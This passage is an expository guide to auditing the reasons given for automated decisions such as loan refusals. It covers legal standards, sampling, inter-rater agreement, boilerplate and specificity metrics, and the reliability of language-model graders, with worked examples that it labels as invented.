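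In Patel v Canada (2020), the same court had said that visa officers with a heavy caseload may write brief reasons, but the reasons still have to respond to the evidence the applicant submitted. Standard wording therefore doesn't make a decision unreasonable by itself. A refusal because of "limited ties to your home country" could be reasonable for an applicant with no family or job there. The same refusal could be unreasonable if the applicant had sent proof of a business and three children at home and the officer didn't address it. An auditor can test this by picking the strongest evidence in the applicant's favour and checking whether the reasons respond to it.

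A judge who compares the notes with the file can see when a reason does not fit, but if the officer chose the wording before opening the file and it happens to fit, the comparison will not reveal it.

### How much detail small decisions need

Writing detailed reasons takes time. Spending five minutes on each of the platforms' 12 million daily statements would have required 125,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Critics also fear that officials who have to give detailed reasons will decide first and have somebody write a defence afterwards. A lawyer can make a reason longer and more polished without making it better evidence of what happened.

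Courts have responded to the point about cost by letting the required detail vary. Under Sytraval, reasons must suit the measure and its circumstances but need not cover every relevant fact. In Vavilov, the court expected more from officials when a decision has severe consequences for someone. In the essay *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, the American law professor Pasquale (2025) accepts that some decisions hardly need reasons. A short description is enough if a video shows a driver passing a red light. It is also enough for an online fishing licence application, because little is at stake, as long as the applicant can appeal to a person nearby.

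Pasquale limits this exception to cases that are both simple and low in stakes, but the Austrian phone contract shows why low stakes are not enough. At €10 a month the stakes look small, yet a customer with a good score had no way to guess why she failed. Detail also takes little effort to include when the system already holds it, as with the 46% that the lender had to calculate in order to refuse the applicant. The proportionality argument is much stronger for decisions that require somebody to weigh evidence and then write about it.

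Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, would focus on the information and data behind each decision. They argue that an official who formally approves an automated result cannot really check it without a detailed account of that material. This seems a sensible priority for lenders too, since an applicant is more likely to spot a wrong income figure than a flaw in the scoring method.

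The worry about late drafting is harder to answer. Chenery and Regents give an agency a reason to record its grounds when it decides, but a language model can write three paragraphs of justification one second after a scoring model refuses an application. If the language model had only the outcome to work from, its text is still an after-the-fact defence, even though it was written almost immediately. An auditor should therefore ask what information the language model had, as well as when it wrote the justification.

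### Whether somebody has to have reasoned

Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google system to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, which would cut the time spent on each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each draft. Pasquale asks whether such a text can be a reason if the referee only agreed with it.

He gives two arguments for saying no. The first is that a language model only predicts the next word and cannot appreciate what a refusal would mean for the person concerned. This depends on a disputed view of what such models do. The second argument does not depend on that view and draws on the Australian case Tickner v Chapman. A minister had to consider objections to a development on land that Aboriginal women held sacred, and he relied on a summary. The judges held that the minister had to apply his own mind to the objections.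 The argument is that if a summary by human staff was not good enough, one by a machine is not either, however well it reads.

In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) argue instead that the law should hold automated decisions to the standard it already applies to human ones, which is that the reasons refer to the relevant law and facts. Since nobody requires an account of how a caseworker's brain works, they think nobody should reject a system merely because its inner workings are opaque. They propose an "administrative Turing test", under which an authority may use the system's decisions only if a caseworker cannot immediately tell them from human ones.

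The comparison with human caseworkers is fair, but the proposed test is weak on the most important point, which is whether the decision was based on the stated reason. Record C reads exactly like record B, so a caseworker would accept both. The test can show that a text has the form of a good reason, but judges sometimes reject such a reason because nobody acted on it, as in Department of Commerce v New York. With software, an auditor can at least change the stated factor and see whether the decision changes, which she cannot do with a minister.

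Olsen and colleagues also list the purposes of giving reasons, which helps settle part of the dispute. Reasons help a citizen challenge a decision and a court review it, and a generated text can serve both purposes if it is accurate. Reasons are also supposed to improve the decision, because someone who has to write them checks the facts against the law more carefully. A text that a program generates after the decision is made cannot have that effect unless the person who signs it makes that check.

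Whether generated text is enough therefore depends on the duty. Regulation B requires a lender to give the factors it actually used, and software can report those without anyone considering the applicant. The people who wrote the 40% limit did the reasoning in advance. Where a law requires a particular person to consider the case, as in Tickner, that person's signature under a generated text does not prove that they did. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on the EU's duty to give reasons, concludes that the duty is a useful starting point for automated administration but leaves several aspects unclear.

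It is difficult to prove that an official did not think about a case. Pasquale cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha's doubts about "thoughtfulness audits", which are costly and must first define rubber-stamping. But in extreme cases, simple evidence is enough. In Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection, an Australian court set aside two visa cancellations because the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on more than 700 pages of material.

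## Reading a sample of records for substance

If a trained reader needs ten minutes to judge one reason, reading all 1,000 of the lender's monthly refusals would take about 167 hours. A sample of 60 would take ten hours, and if the auditor draws it properly, it can support a fairly precise statement about the rest.

### Drawing the sample

The auditor should draw the sample herself. If the lender chooses the records, it can choose its best ones, and no calculation will correct for that. She should also copy the records before telling the lender which ones she will read, because the survey by Chappidi and colleagues includes an account of staff altering data before audits.

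She should draw her sample from a list of the refusal letters sent, because a sample of records would miss any refusal that has no record. If the lender cannot produce the record for a sampled letter, she should count that as a failure and not draw another letter to replace it. Brandes allowed replacements in his sample of platform statements, and skipped one platform whose page he could not retrieve. That probably did little harm in a study of public web pages, but a lender has a motive to lose a bad record.

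A computer can shuffle the letters into a random order using a starting number, called a seed, and reproduce that order from the same seed. Brandes fixed his order this way and published a program that checks whether his sample followed it. If the auditor records her seed before she starts, the lender can later confirm that she did not deliberately pick bad records.

A simple random sample may miss the cases that matter most. Suppose the system refused 900 of the 1,000 applications on its own, staff overrode the system to refuse another 80, and the remaining 20 were for very large loans. A simple sample of 60 would contain about five overrides and have a 29% chance of containing no large loans. The auditor can avoid this by dividing the refusals into strata, which are groups that she samples separately. She might read 60 of the system's refusals, 30 of the overrides and all 20 of the large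 loans.

### What 60 records can show

Suppose the auditor reads 59 of the system's refusals and finds no hollow justification. If 5% of all the refusals were hollow, each record she drew would have a 95% chance of not being hollow, and the chance of drawing 59 such records in a row would be 0.95^59, or about 0.05. She can therefore state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the refusals are hollow. A sample of 59 would be enough even if the system had issued a million refusals. To state with the same confidence that fewer than 1% are hollow, she would have to read 299 records without finding a hollow one.

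The statement no longer holds if even one of the 59 records is hollow. An auditor who wants to allow for one hollow record has to plan for a sample of 93 from the start. If she extends the sample only after finding a hollow record, she gives the lender a second chance to pass, which the calculation does not account for.

She will more often find several hollow records. If she finds nine in 60, the estimate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 26% by Wilson's method, which works well for small samples. Among the 900 refusals, about 70 to 235 would be hollow. The range is wide, but it is enough to reject a claim that fewer than 5% are hollow.

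To combine the strata, she has to weight each one by its size. Suppose 9 of the 60 system refusals, 12 of the 30 overrides and 2 of the 20 large loans are hollow. That is 23 hollow records in 110, or 21%, which is too high for the lender as a whole because she deliberately read a larger share of the overrides. Applying each stratum's rate to all the records in that stratum gives an estimate of 135 + 32 + 2 = 169 hollow records in 1,000, or about 17%.

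### Four questions that a generic reason fails

The most useful question is whether the stated reason would be just as true of other decisions. Brandes used this substitution test to grade platform statements. An auditor can apply it literally by reading the reason from one file against the next few files in her sample. The reason in record A, "Does not meet our lending criteria", is true of every applicant the lender has refused, whereas the sentence in record B about €989 and 46% of income is almost certainly false of the next applicant.

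The result depends on which decisions she compares. The reason "Repayments too high for income" is false for an applicant refused over a forged payslip, but true for everyone refused on affordability. Comparing only decisions made on the same ground, as Brandes did, makes the test harder to pass. It also makes the test more useful to the applicant, who usually wants to know more than the ground for refusal.

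A writer can pass the substitution test by adding an irrelevant detail. "The applicant, a teacher from Leeds, does not meet our lending criteria" fits few other files but does not explain the refusal. The reader should also ask which fact would have to change for the outcome to change. A different job or city presumably would not change it. From record B, she can work out that an income of €2,472.50 would have brought the repayments down to 40%.

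She then opens the evidence that the record cites and checks whether it supports the finding. If the payslips show €2,400 a month instead of €2,150, the reason is specific but wrong. Finally, she looks through the file for evidence against the finding, such as an employer's letter confirming a pay rise, and checks whether the reason addresses it. She needs the whole file for this check, because a writer who ignored the letter probably didn't list it in the record. Courts make a similar check when they review visa refusals.

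In the table, the payslips match the stated income and the applicants' files contain no contrary evidence.

| Question | A: stock phrase | B: sound | C: postcode decided | D: wrong limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the reason be equally true of other refusals on the same ground? | Yes, so it fails | No | No | No |
| Which fact would change the outcome? | None given | Income or repayments | Income or repayments, apparently | Income or repayments |
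| Does the cited material support the finding? | Nothing cited | Yes | Yes | No, policy 3.2 allows 50% for this loan |
| Does the reason deal with contrary evidence? | No sign that anyone looked | None in the file | None in the file | It ignores the 50% limit |

Record C passes all four questions because it reads exactly like record B. Finding out that the postcode decided the outcome would require testing the scoring system. The claim that fewer than 5% of the refusals are hollow therefore covers only hollow reasons that a reader can recognise, since all 59 records in a clean sample could be like C.

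### Checking form before substance

Safety engineers have a similar problem when they review long written arguments that a braking system, for example, is safe. These arguments divide a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence such as a test report. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), a guide to drawing these arguments as diagrams, describes a four-step review followed by an audit of the evidence. The review derives from work by the safety researcher Tim Kelly.

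| Step | What the reviewer of a safety argument does | The same step for a loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comprehension | Identifies the claims, assumptions and evidence | Finds the outcome, the rule and the facts |
| 2. Well-formedness | Looks for circular arguments and unsupported claims | Rejects record A, which offers no fact in support |
| 3. Expressive sufficiency | Checks that the author has explained each step well enough to follow | Sends back "repayments would take 46% of income" if no limit is given |
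| 4. Criticism and defeat | Judges whether the premises are strong enough for the conclusion | Finds that the limit in record D does not apply to this loan |
| 5. Evidence audit | Confirms that the cited items exist and support the claims | Compares the €2,150 with the payslips |

The later steps take more effort and more knowledge of the subject than the early ones, and software can do part of step 2. SCSC advises reviewers to consider stopping when a step fails, since an argument may look weak at step 4 only because its author did not make it clear at step 3. This is another reason to run the completeness check first. An auditor who stops early must still count the record as a failure, because dropping it from the sample would make her estimate of the failure rate too low.

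SCSC distinguishes two ways to attack an argument at step 4. To rebut it, the reviewer gives evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as a bank statement showing that the applicant's income is higher than the lender thinks. To undercut it, she accepts the premises but shows that the conclusion does not follow. In SCSC's example, a driver travelling at 80 mph seems to be breaking the speed limit until the reviewer learns that the road is private. Record D can be undercut in the same way. The repayments would take 46% of income, but the 40% limit does not apply to this type of loan.

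A reviewer can undercut an argument only if she knows about the private road or the exception in policy 3.2. Someone who has never worked with the lender's policies can apply the substitution test but will probably miss record D. At least one reader should therefore know the policies but not have helped make the decisions.

SCSC also recommends checking how much room for error an argument leaves. The applicant was at 46% against a limit of 40%, so a small mistake in her income would not have changed the outcome. Had she been at 40.2%, an error of €15 a month could have reversed it, and the reader should then check the payslips more carefully.

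### A scoring guide

If readers can answer only yes or no, they have to decide for themselves how specific a reason must be to earn a yes. Words such as "good" and "clear" leave the same decision to them. A scoring guide should describe what the text contains at each level. The following guide covers only specificity.

| Level | What the reader finds in the reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the outcome, or the name of a rule | "Does not meet our lending criteria" |
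| 1 | The ground, without a fact about this applicant | "Repayments too high for income" |
| 2 | A fact about this applicant, but not how the rule applies to it | "Repayments would take 46% of income" |
| 3 | The fact, the rule and the step between them | "46% of income, above the 40% limit in policy 3.2" |

An auditor could treat levels 0 and 1 as lacking substance. She should grade the supporting evidence on a separate scale, because record D reaches level 3 for specificity but cites the wrong limit. Adding the two grades would hide this error.

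*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offers some support for describing visible features. In its comparison, automated graders agreed with human raters most closely where the description of a level referred to something visible in the text. They did worse where a level seemed to depend on the raters' habits or on other texts the raters had in mind. A new human reader would probably have the same trouble, so it makes sense to write such habits into the guide.

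The auditor should also test the guide on records outside her sample before she starts. Brandes decided how to grade short reasons such as "Photo Quality Issue" only after he had begun reading, and he first presented his grades as if this later, stricter interpretation had been the original rule. The mistake was found in a review. If a rule still proves ambiguous halfway through, she should report the counts under both interpretations, as he did.

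### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The interval of 8% to 26% accounts for chance in which records were sampled, but not for mistakes by the readers. Suppose they wrongly flag 10% of sound reasons and miss 20% of hollow ones. If only about 7% of the records were hollow, they would still flag 15%. The auditor seldom knows these error rates, but she can at least have two people grade the same records independently and compare the results.

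In this invented example, two readers grade the 60 system refusals.

| | Reader 2: hollow | Reader 2: not hollow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: hollow | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Reader 1: not hollow | 3 | 48 | 51 |
| Total | 9 | 51 | 60 |

They agree on 54 of the 60 records, or 90%. But two people who each flagged nine records at random would also agree on most of them, because most records would get no flag from either. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

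kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Both readers would flag the same record by chance with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and both would pass it with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

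Now suppose each reader flags only three records as hollow, and they flag different ones. They still agree on 54 of the 60, all of them records that neither flagged, but the expected agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to −0.05. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) reports a similar result in real data. Two annotators who both used a label very rarely agreed about it on 98.99% of items, but their kappa was nearly zero.

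If neither reader flags anything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. So if both readers pass all 59 records in a sample, the auditor cannot use kappa to tell whether they read carefully. She could mix in a few records that she knows lack substance, check whether the readers flag them, and leave them out of the estimate.

When a scale has several levels, measured agreement also depends on how heavily the auditor counts a near miss. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters graded seven methods of governing AI systems. They gave the same grade five times and differed by one level twice. Plain kappa was 0.53, a version that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.63, and one that gives more credit was 0.74. By a common rule of thumb, 0.53 is "moderate" agreement and 0.74 is "substantial". One different grade would have changed the 0.74 by about 0.13. An auditor should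 therefore name the version she used and report the raw counts with it.

### How well people agree about reasons

Studies of people who grade arguments and explanations mostly find weak agreement. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed a forecasting tournament in which participants rated the reasons others gave for their predictions. The raters were experienced and had a guide the organisers had developed over four seasons. Across 850 pairs of raters who had graded at least 100 of the same texts, kappa averaged only 0.24 on the five-level scale. Collapsing the grades to two levels lowered kappa to 0.12, although the raters still agreed 68.6% of the time. The lower kappa is another argument for using more than two levels.

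The raters also favoured long texts. Their average ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), while length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy. They gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, although it was one of the clearest signs of a poor forecast. An auditor should warn her readers about both habits, since a language model can easily write a long and confident reason.

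The tournament also suggests that how good a reason sounds is a poor guide to the merits of the decision. The correlation between the ratings of a text and the accuracy of its forecast was only 0.07. It rose to 0.40 when Karvetski and colleagues averaged over at least ten texts by the same forecaster, so readers may learn more about a decision-maker than about any one decision. Loan refusals differ from forecasts, however, and a reader who can open policy 3.2 has more information than the raters had.

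Other studies suggest that agreement depends largely on what people are asked to judge. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), ten people judged each argument, and average kappa was 0.12 for how good it was but 0.83 for which side it took. The second question has an answer that a reader can point to in the text. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), people graded arguments on several aspects of quality, and agreement never exceeded 0.55. One annotator took a possibly ironic argument literally and called it very weak, while another thought the irony made it highly effective.

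Published figures can also overstate how well readers agree. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, compared experts and students who graded arguments on 15 aspects of quality. The three experts had been selected from a group of seven for an earlier project because they agreed well in a trial. For the 163 arguments with more than three student ratings, the researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed best. An auditor who selected readers or ratings this way would get a higher kappa without making the guide any clearer.

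Higher agreement is possible. Two people who graded pupils' essays for *A School Student Essay Corpus* (2024) reached between 0.77 and 0.95 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts judged whether a model's answers were politically neutral and reached 0.72, above the study's minimum of 0.67. A senior expert settled their disagreements. In the invented example, the lender's auditor could likewise have a third reader decide the six disputed records, and would report the kappa of 0.61 from before that step.

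Averaging more readers' ratings also helps, but it has limits. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) collected about 24 sets of ratings for each explanation of an automated decision. Individual raters agreed little with one another, and even the averages were only modestly reliable.

None of these studies measured agreement on the reasons in real decision records, so an auditor can't count on a particular kappa. The contrast between 0.83 and 0.12 suggests that she will get more consistent answers by asking "does the reason give a fact about this applicant?" than "is this a good reason?"

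Readers can also agree with each other and be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer instructions could make language models agree more with each other on a set of text summaries without bringing them closer to human experts. Similarly, two people trained by the same manager could make the same mistake, so the planted hollow records are worth including even when kappa is high.

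### The audit of New York City's hiring law

In New York City, two public bodies reviewed the same companies and got very different results. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025.

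According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these involved the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted what the law requires.

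The reviewers examined published bias audits and notices, not records of individual decisions about candidates, but they similarly had to judge whether an existing document was good enough. DLA Piper reports that the department did not use its own "Enforcement Workbook" or consult the city's technology office, which is one likely cause of the gap. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, also see signs of gaps in the department's review criteria.

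The higher count may not be correct. The 17 issues are potential violations, and the department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to commit to a full investigation of the 17 issues. The two totals are not enough to calculate a kappa, which requires each body's verdict on each company.

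The choice of companies also limits the result. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified companies with published audits. The sample therefore excluded employers that had published nothing. A sample of records has the same limitation, since it excludes any refusal that was never recorded.

Complaints would not have filled the gap. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. A lender that receives few complaints about its reasons should check whether complaints are reaching it before treating the low number as reassuring.

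### Reporting two results

The auditor should report completeness and substantive quality separately, because software checks every record for completeness while people read a sample for substance. In this invented report, 985 of the lender's 1,000 records are complete, and a third reader has settled the disagreements about substance.

| Result | Records examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All 1,000 | 985 have every component (98.5%) |
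| Substantive quality: system refusals | 60 of 900 | 9 hollow (15%, interval 8% to 26%) |
| Substantive quality: staff overrides | 30 of 80 | 12 hollow (40%, interval 25% to 58%) |
| Substantive quality: large loans | All 20 | 2 hollow (10%) |

The interval for the overrides is slightly too wide because the formula does not account for the auditor having read 30 of only 80 overrides. The large loans need no interval because she read all of them. She should add the kappa, the scoring guide and the number of disputed records, and state that her readers could not have detected a false reason like the one in record C.

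For each hollow record, she should also report which question it failed. The lender can then see that its overrides need attention first, and whether staff are leaving out the facts or citing the wrong rule. SCSC gives similar advice to reviewers of safety arguments, noting that "lack of coverage" is a more helpful comment to an author than "insufficient argument".

A manager may still want a single score, such as the average of the completeness rate (98.5%) and the estimated share of records that are not hollow (83%, weighted across the strata), which is about 91%. The lender could raise that score by filling in the 15 missing entries, without improving any of the recorded reasons.

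## Screening many records with software

Online platforms sent 12 million statements to the EU's database each day. An auditor who read a few hundred of them could estimate the share that lacked substance, but would miss nearly all such statements. Software can search every record for suspect text, but someone has to decide what makes text suspect and check how often the search is wrong.

### Repeated reasons

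The easiest thing to look for is the same reason in more than one record:

repetition rate = records whose reason also appears in another record / all records

Suppose 620 of the lender's 1,000 refusals contain the stock sentence "does not meet our lending criteria", 180 contain one of four other stock sentences, and 200 each contain a unique sentence. The repetition rate is 800/1,000, or 80%. Grouping identical texts also saves reading time, because an auditor can judge how specific 800 records are by reading five sentences.

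Changing a single word defeats an exact match, so a better screen compares short sequences of words:

overlap = sequences found in both texts / sequences found in at least one

"The applicant does not meet our current lending criteria for this product" and the same sentence ending in "loan" each contain ten three-word sequences. They share nine of the 11 different sequences, an overlap of 82%. Two sound reasons can overlap much less. "Repayments would take 46% of income, above the 40% limit in policy 3.2" and the same sentence with 52% instead of 46% share eight of 14 sequences, or 57%. A threshold of 80% would flag the stock phrases but not the sound reasons.

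That threshold would not work for longer texts. Two 60-word paragraphs that differ only by one number in the middle have an overlap of 90%, even though that number may be the only part that concerns the applicant. Conversely, if a language model words the same empty reason differently in every record, the overlap falls but the applicants learn nothing more.

### The share of particulars

American companies must describe their main risks in their annual reports, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has criticised descriptions that would fit any company. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific companies' risk descriptions were by using software to count the people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates in them.

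specificity = number of particulars / number of words

Their example of a specific sentence is "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", which scores 22% because two of its nine words, "China" and "Microsoft", are particulars. A version with only "geographic segment" and "supplier" in their place scores zero.

The reason in the lender's record B contains four particulars (repayments of €989, an income of €2,150, and the figures 46% and 40%) in 24 words, a score of 17%. Record A, the stock phrase, scores zero. Records C and D score about the same as B because they contain the same figures, even though the postcode decided the outcome in C and D applies the wrong limit.

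Hope and colleagues tested the score against human judgment by asking accounting students to rate how specific 95 risk sections were, and received 94 responses. The average rating fell steadily from the fifth of texts with the highest software scores to the fifth with the lowest. For individual texts the correlation was 0.51, so the score accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. The score is accurate enough to decide which texts to read first, but not to reject a particular one.

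Hope and colleagues also found that share prices moved more, up or down, in the three days around the filing of a more specific report. When they matched the 2006 scores to price movements from 2001 to 2004, before companies had to publish the section, the relationship disappeared. Investors seem to have responded to the text and not just to the type of company that writes specifically. But the study assumes that a company can withhold details and cannot publish false ones, and an auditor of decision records has no reason to make that assumption.

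Specific details can also impress readers for reasons other than their accuracy. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which names and figures made people more willing to invest when the text discussed a risk's causes, because the uncertainty felt more knowable.

The score has two further weaknesses when applied to short reasons. Irrelevant details can distort it, just as they can distort the substitution test. For example, "On 3 March 2026 the Dublin office decided that the application does not meet our lending criteria" scores 12%. The lender could reduce this problem by counting only particulars that match the applicant's own data. The score also misses facts outside its seven categories. The only platform statement that Brandes graded as specific under his stricter reading named two browser permissions, which are not people, places, organisations,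 amounts or dates.

### Boilerplate across many documents

A text can also consist partly of boilerplate. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, measured boilerplate in the annual reports of more than 15,000 companies from 42 countries. They looked for four-word phrases that appeared in at least 60% of the reports from a company's home country, and counted every word of any sentence containing such a phrase as boilerplate.

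boilerplate = words in sentences with a common phrase / all words

Suppose a refusal letter says, "We have carefully considered your application for credit. Repayments would take 46% of your income." If 70% of the lender's letters contain "have carefully considered your", and no phrase in the second sentence is that common, the whole first sentence counts as boilerplate. It has eight of the 15 words, so the text is 53% boilerplate.

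Some common phrases are harmless, such as "as a result of", and the law requires others. Lang and Stice-Lawrence therefore left out sentences with phrases found in more than 80% of a country's reports, or in at least 75% of all the reports. This rule would be dangerous for a lender. Record A counts as pure boilerplate when its stock phrase appears in 620 of 1,000 refusals, but it would score zero if the phrase appeared in 900, because the rule would exclude the phrase. A lender should list the sentences that the law requires and exclude only those.

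The evidence for this measure is less direct than a comparison with human ratings. Companies with less boilerplate tended to have shares that were easier to trade, more analysts following them and more institutional owners. Boilerplate also fell when countries made international accounting standards compulsory. Lang and Stice-Lawrence call their measures exploratory. The association with share trading is some reason to think the measure picks up uninformative text, but an auditor cannot learn from it how many of the flagged sentences a reader would find useless.

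### When repetition is correct

If 90 applicants sent no proof of identity, 90 identical reasons may be right. Different wording would be suspicious, because it could mean that the lender treated the same omission differently. The American accounting standards board, as quoted by Lang and Stice-Lawrence, states the principle that "like things must look alike and different things must look different".

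The two researchers treat similarity as a virtue in another part of their study. They measure how comparable companies' reports are with cosine similarity, which depends on how often each word appears and not on word order. It is 0 for texts with no words in common and 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. They compare each company only with others in its industry, or with the 30 of those closest in size if there are more than 30. The same amount of shared wording can be a merit if the companies have the same problems and a fault if they don't.

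An auditor should therefore compare the repetition in the reasons with the variation in the facts. For each repeated reason, software can list the rules applied and the range of the relevant figures:

| Repeated reason | Refusals | Rules applied | Facts in these records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof of identity by the deadline | 90 | One | The identity field is empty in all 90 | Repetition fits the facts |
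| Does not meet our lending criteria | 620 | Three | Repayments range from 12% to 78% of income | Read these first |

The comparison reduces false alarms but depends on the facts in the record, which the lender also wrote. If a clerk leaves the identity field empty by mistake, the repeated reason will look justified.

### Asking a language model about content

An organisation can use a language model to grade whether the facts in a record support its conclusion, which a word count cannot show. The model receives the record and a scoring guide, then returns a verdict and quotes the passages that support it. A separate program can then check that the quotations appear in the record, which exposes invented quotations but not irrelevant ones. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) applies a similar test to models that review company projects, and warns that matching text is not an expert judgment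 of the evidence.

The grader's result depends heavily on the wording of the question. "Is there a reason?" only repeats the completeness check, and record A passes. To answer "Does the reason state a fact about this applicant that bears on the rule?", the grader has to find something like the 46% in record B. The grader can also check whether the reason gives the limit that the lender compared with that fact.

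For some questions, an ordinary program works better than a language model. Canale tested three models on synthetic projects with written rules and structured facts, and they completed between 74% and 95% of individual reviews correctly. An ordinary program that applied the same rules got all 1,700 right. For records like D, a program written to check policy 3.2 is therefore the better choice.

### Whether splitting the judgment helps

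CheckEval, described in *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), uses a language model to turn broad criteria into a detailed checklist, starting from a fixed set of topics and sample questions. Narrow questions should leave a grader less room for interpretation, as they do for human readers, but the improvement depends on the questions chosen.

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested this kind of screening on security reports about invented computer systems. They planted flaws in some reports, such as a missing finding. When asked for one overall verdict, the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every correct report but also every report with a missing finding, because nobody had asked it to check for gaps. With six hand-written yes-or-no questions for each system, it caught all the flaws and still passed 96% of the correct reports. With twelve questions written by another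 model, it also caught every flaw but passed only 4% of the correct reports. Many of those twelve questions checked for things the task had never required, such as advice on fixing the problem.

The hand-written questions had an advantage because their author knew which flaws to expect, so Asgari and colleagues also used answers that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. Half of these answers were faithful, so the average of the two success rates in the table is the overall rate of agreement with the human labels.

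| Instruction to the grader | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84% |
| Three questions | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85% |
| Six questions | 55.6% | 96.2% | 76% |
| Ten questions | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68% |

Asking the grader three questions was barely better than asking for one verdict, and asking ten was much worse. An answer had to pass every question, so each extra question gave the grader another chance to reject a good answer. If ten questions each independently reject 5% of good answers, only about 60% will pass them all. Some questions were also too strict. One forbade any conclusion that the source didn't directly support, but the human annotators had accepted answers that combined several passages.

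The stronger argument for yes-or-no questions is that graders agree more closely when they use them. In the security test, three Claude models using the same hand-written questions each passed between 96% and 100% of the correct reports. When the models graded from 1 to 5 and a report needed a 5 to pass, they passed 13%, 56% and 79%.

*Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (Zietsman, 2026) found similar disagreement using graded scores instead of yes-or-no questions. Three models used the same guide to score 34 files of instructions for coding agents, giving each file 0, 0.5 or 1 point on each of five principles. Claude's average total was 2.24, Codex's 2.51 and Gemini's 3.68. Half the files scored below 2.5 with Claude, but only 15% did with Gemini. Zietsman does not consider this a threat to validity, because all three models scored the same principle lowest. The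 disagreement would matter more to a lender that had to report its failure rate, because a gap this large would let it cut the rate by more than two thirds just by changing the grader.

### How often graders are wrong

Recent studies report fairly high agreement between graders and people, though on easier tasks than judging a justification. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, people labelled 300 answers as correct or incorrect, and the grader matched them on 278 (92.67%). Both the people and the grader compared each answer with a reference answer, but a refused loan has no reference answer showing what a good reason would be.

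*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between a grader and four people on 250 answers to questions about images. But the people were rating how appropriate the grader's judgments were, so those judgments may have influenced their ratings. Most disagreements seemed to come from superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency. Both errors would favour hollow justifications, which often contain the right words, such as "affordability" and "policy".

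Graders can also respond to features unrelated to substance. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) recounts that early research on language models as graders found they tended to favor longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers in their own style. The last tendency matters if a lender uses the same model to write its reasons and to grade them.

A lender could measure these preferences in its own grader by having a writer make 50 hollow reasons three times as long and more fluent, without adding any facts, and counting how many now pass. Human ratings alone would not be a reliable check, because the raters in the forecasting tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied also preferred long texts.

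Software that grades one kind of text well may not grade another kind well. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared models' judgments with people's on 20 datasets and found that agreement varied widely with the property being judged, the source of the text and the expertise of the human judges. Its models are now old, but its advice to test a grader against human judgments on the same task still holds.

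### Scoring evidence before accepting it

Some systems score evidence before they allow an action. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), for example, describes a system that controls what AI agents may do in a company. An agent might have to supply an approved change request before changing software that is in use. The system scores each document on six features: the authority of its source, whether it is current, whether it is signed, whether it has substantive content, whether it refers to a policy, and whether it contradicts other evidence.

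The system multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. It accepts a document only if the score reaches a threshold (0.76 in the reported tests) and the document is the type the rule requires. If the rule requires an approved change request, for example, ten weak documents cannot replace it. If the evidence is insufficient, the system sends the proposed action to a person for review.

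On synthetic evidence, the score ranked a good document above a bad one about 98% of the time. It was much less reliable as a probability, differing from the actual share of good documents by about 23 percentage points on average. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore use it only with a threshold. A lender should be similarly careful with a grader that attaches "90% confidence" to a verdict.

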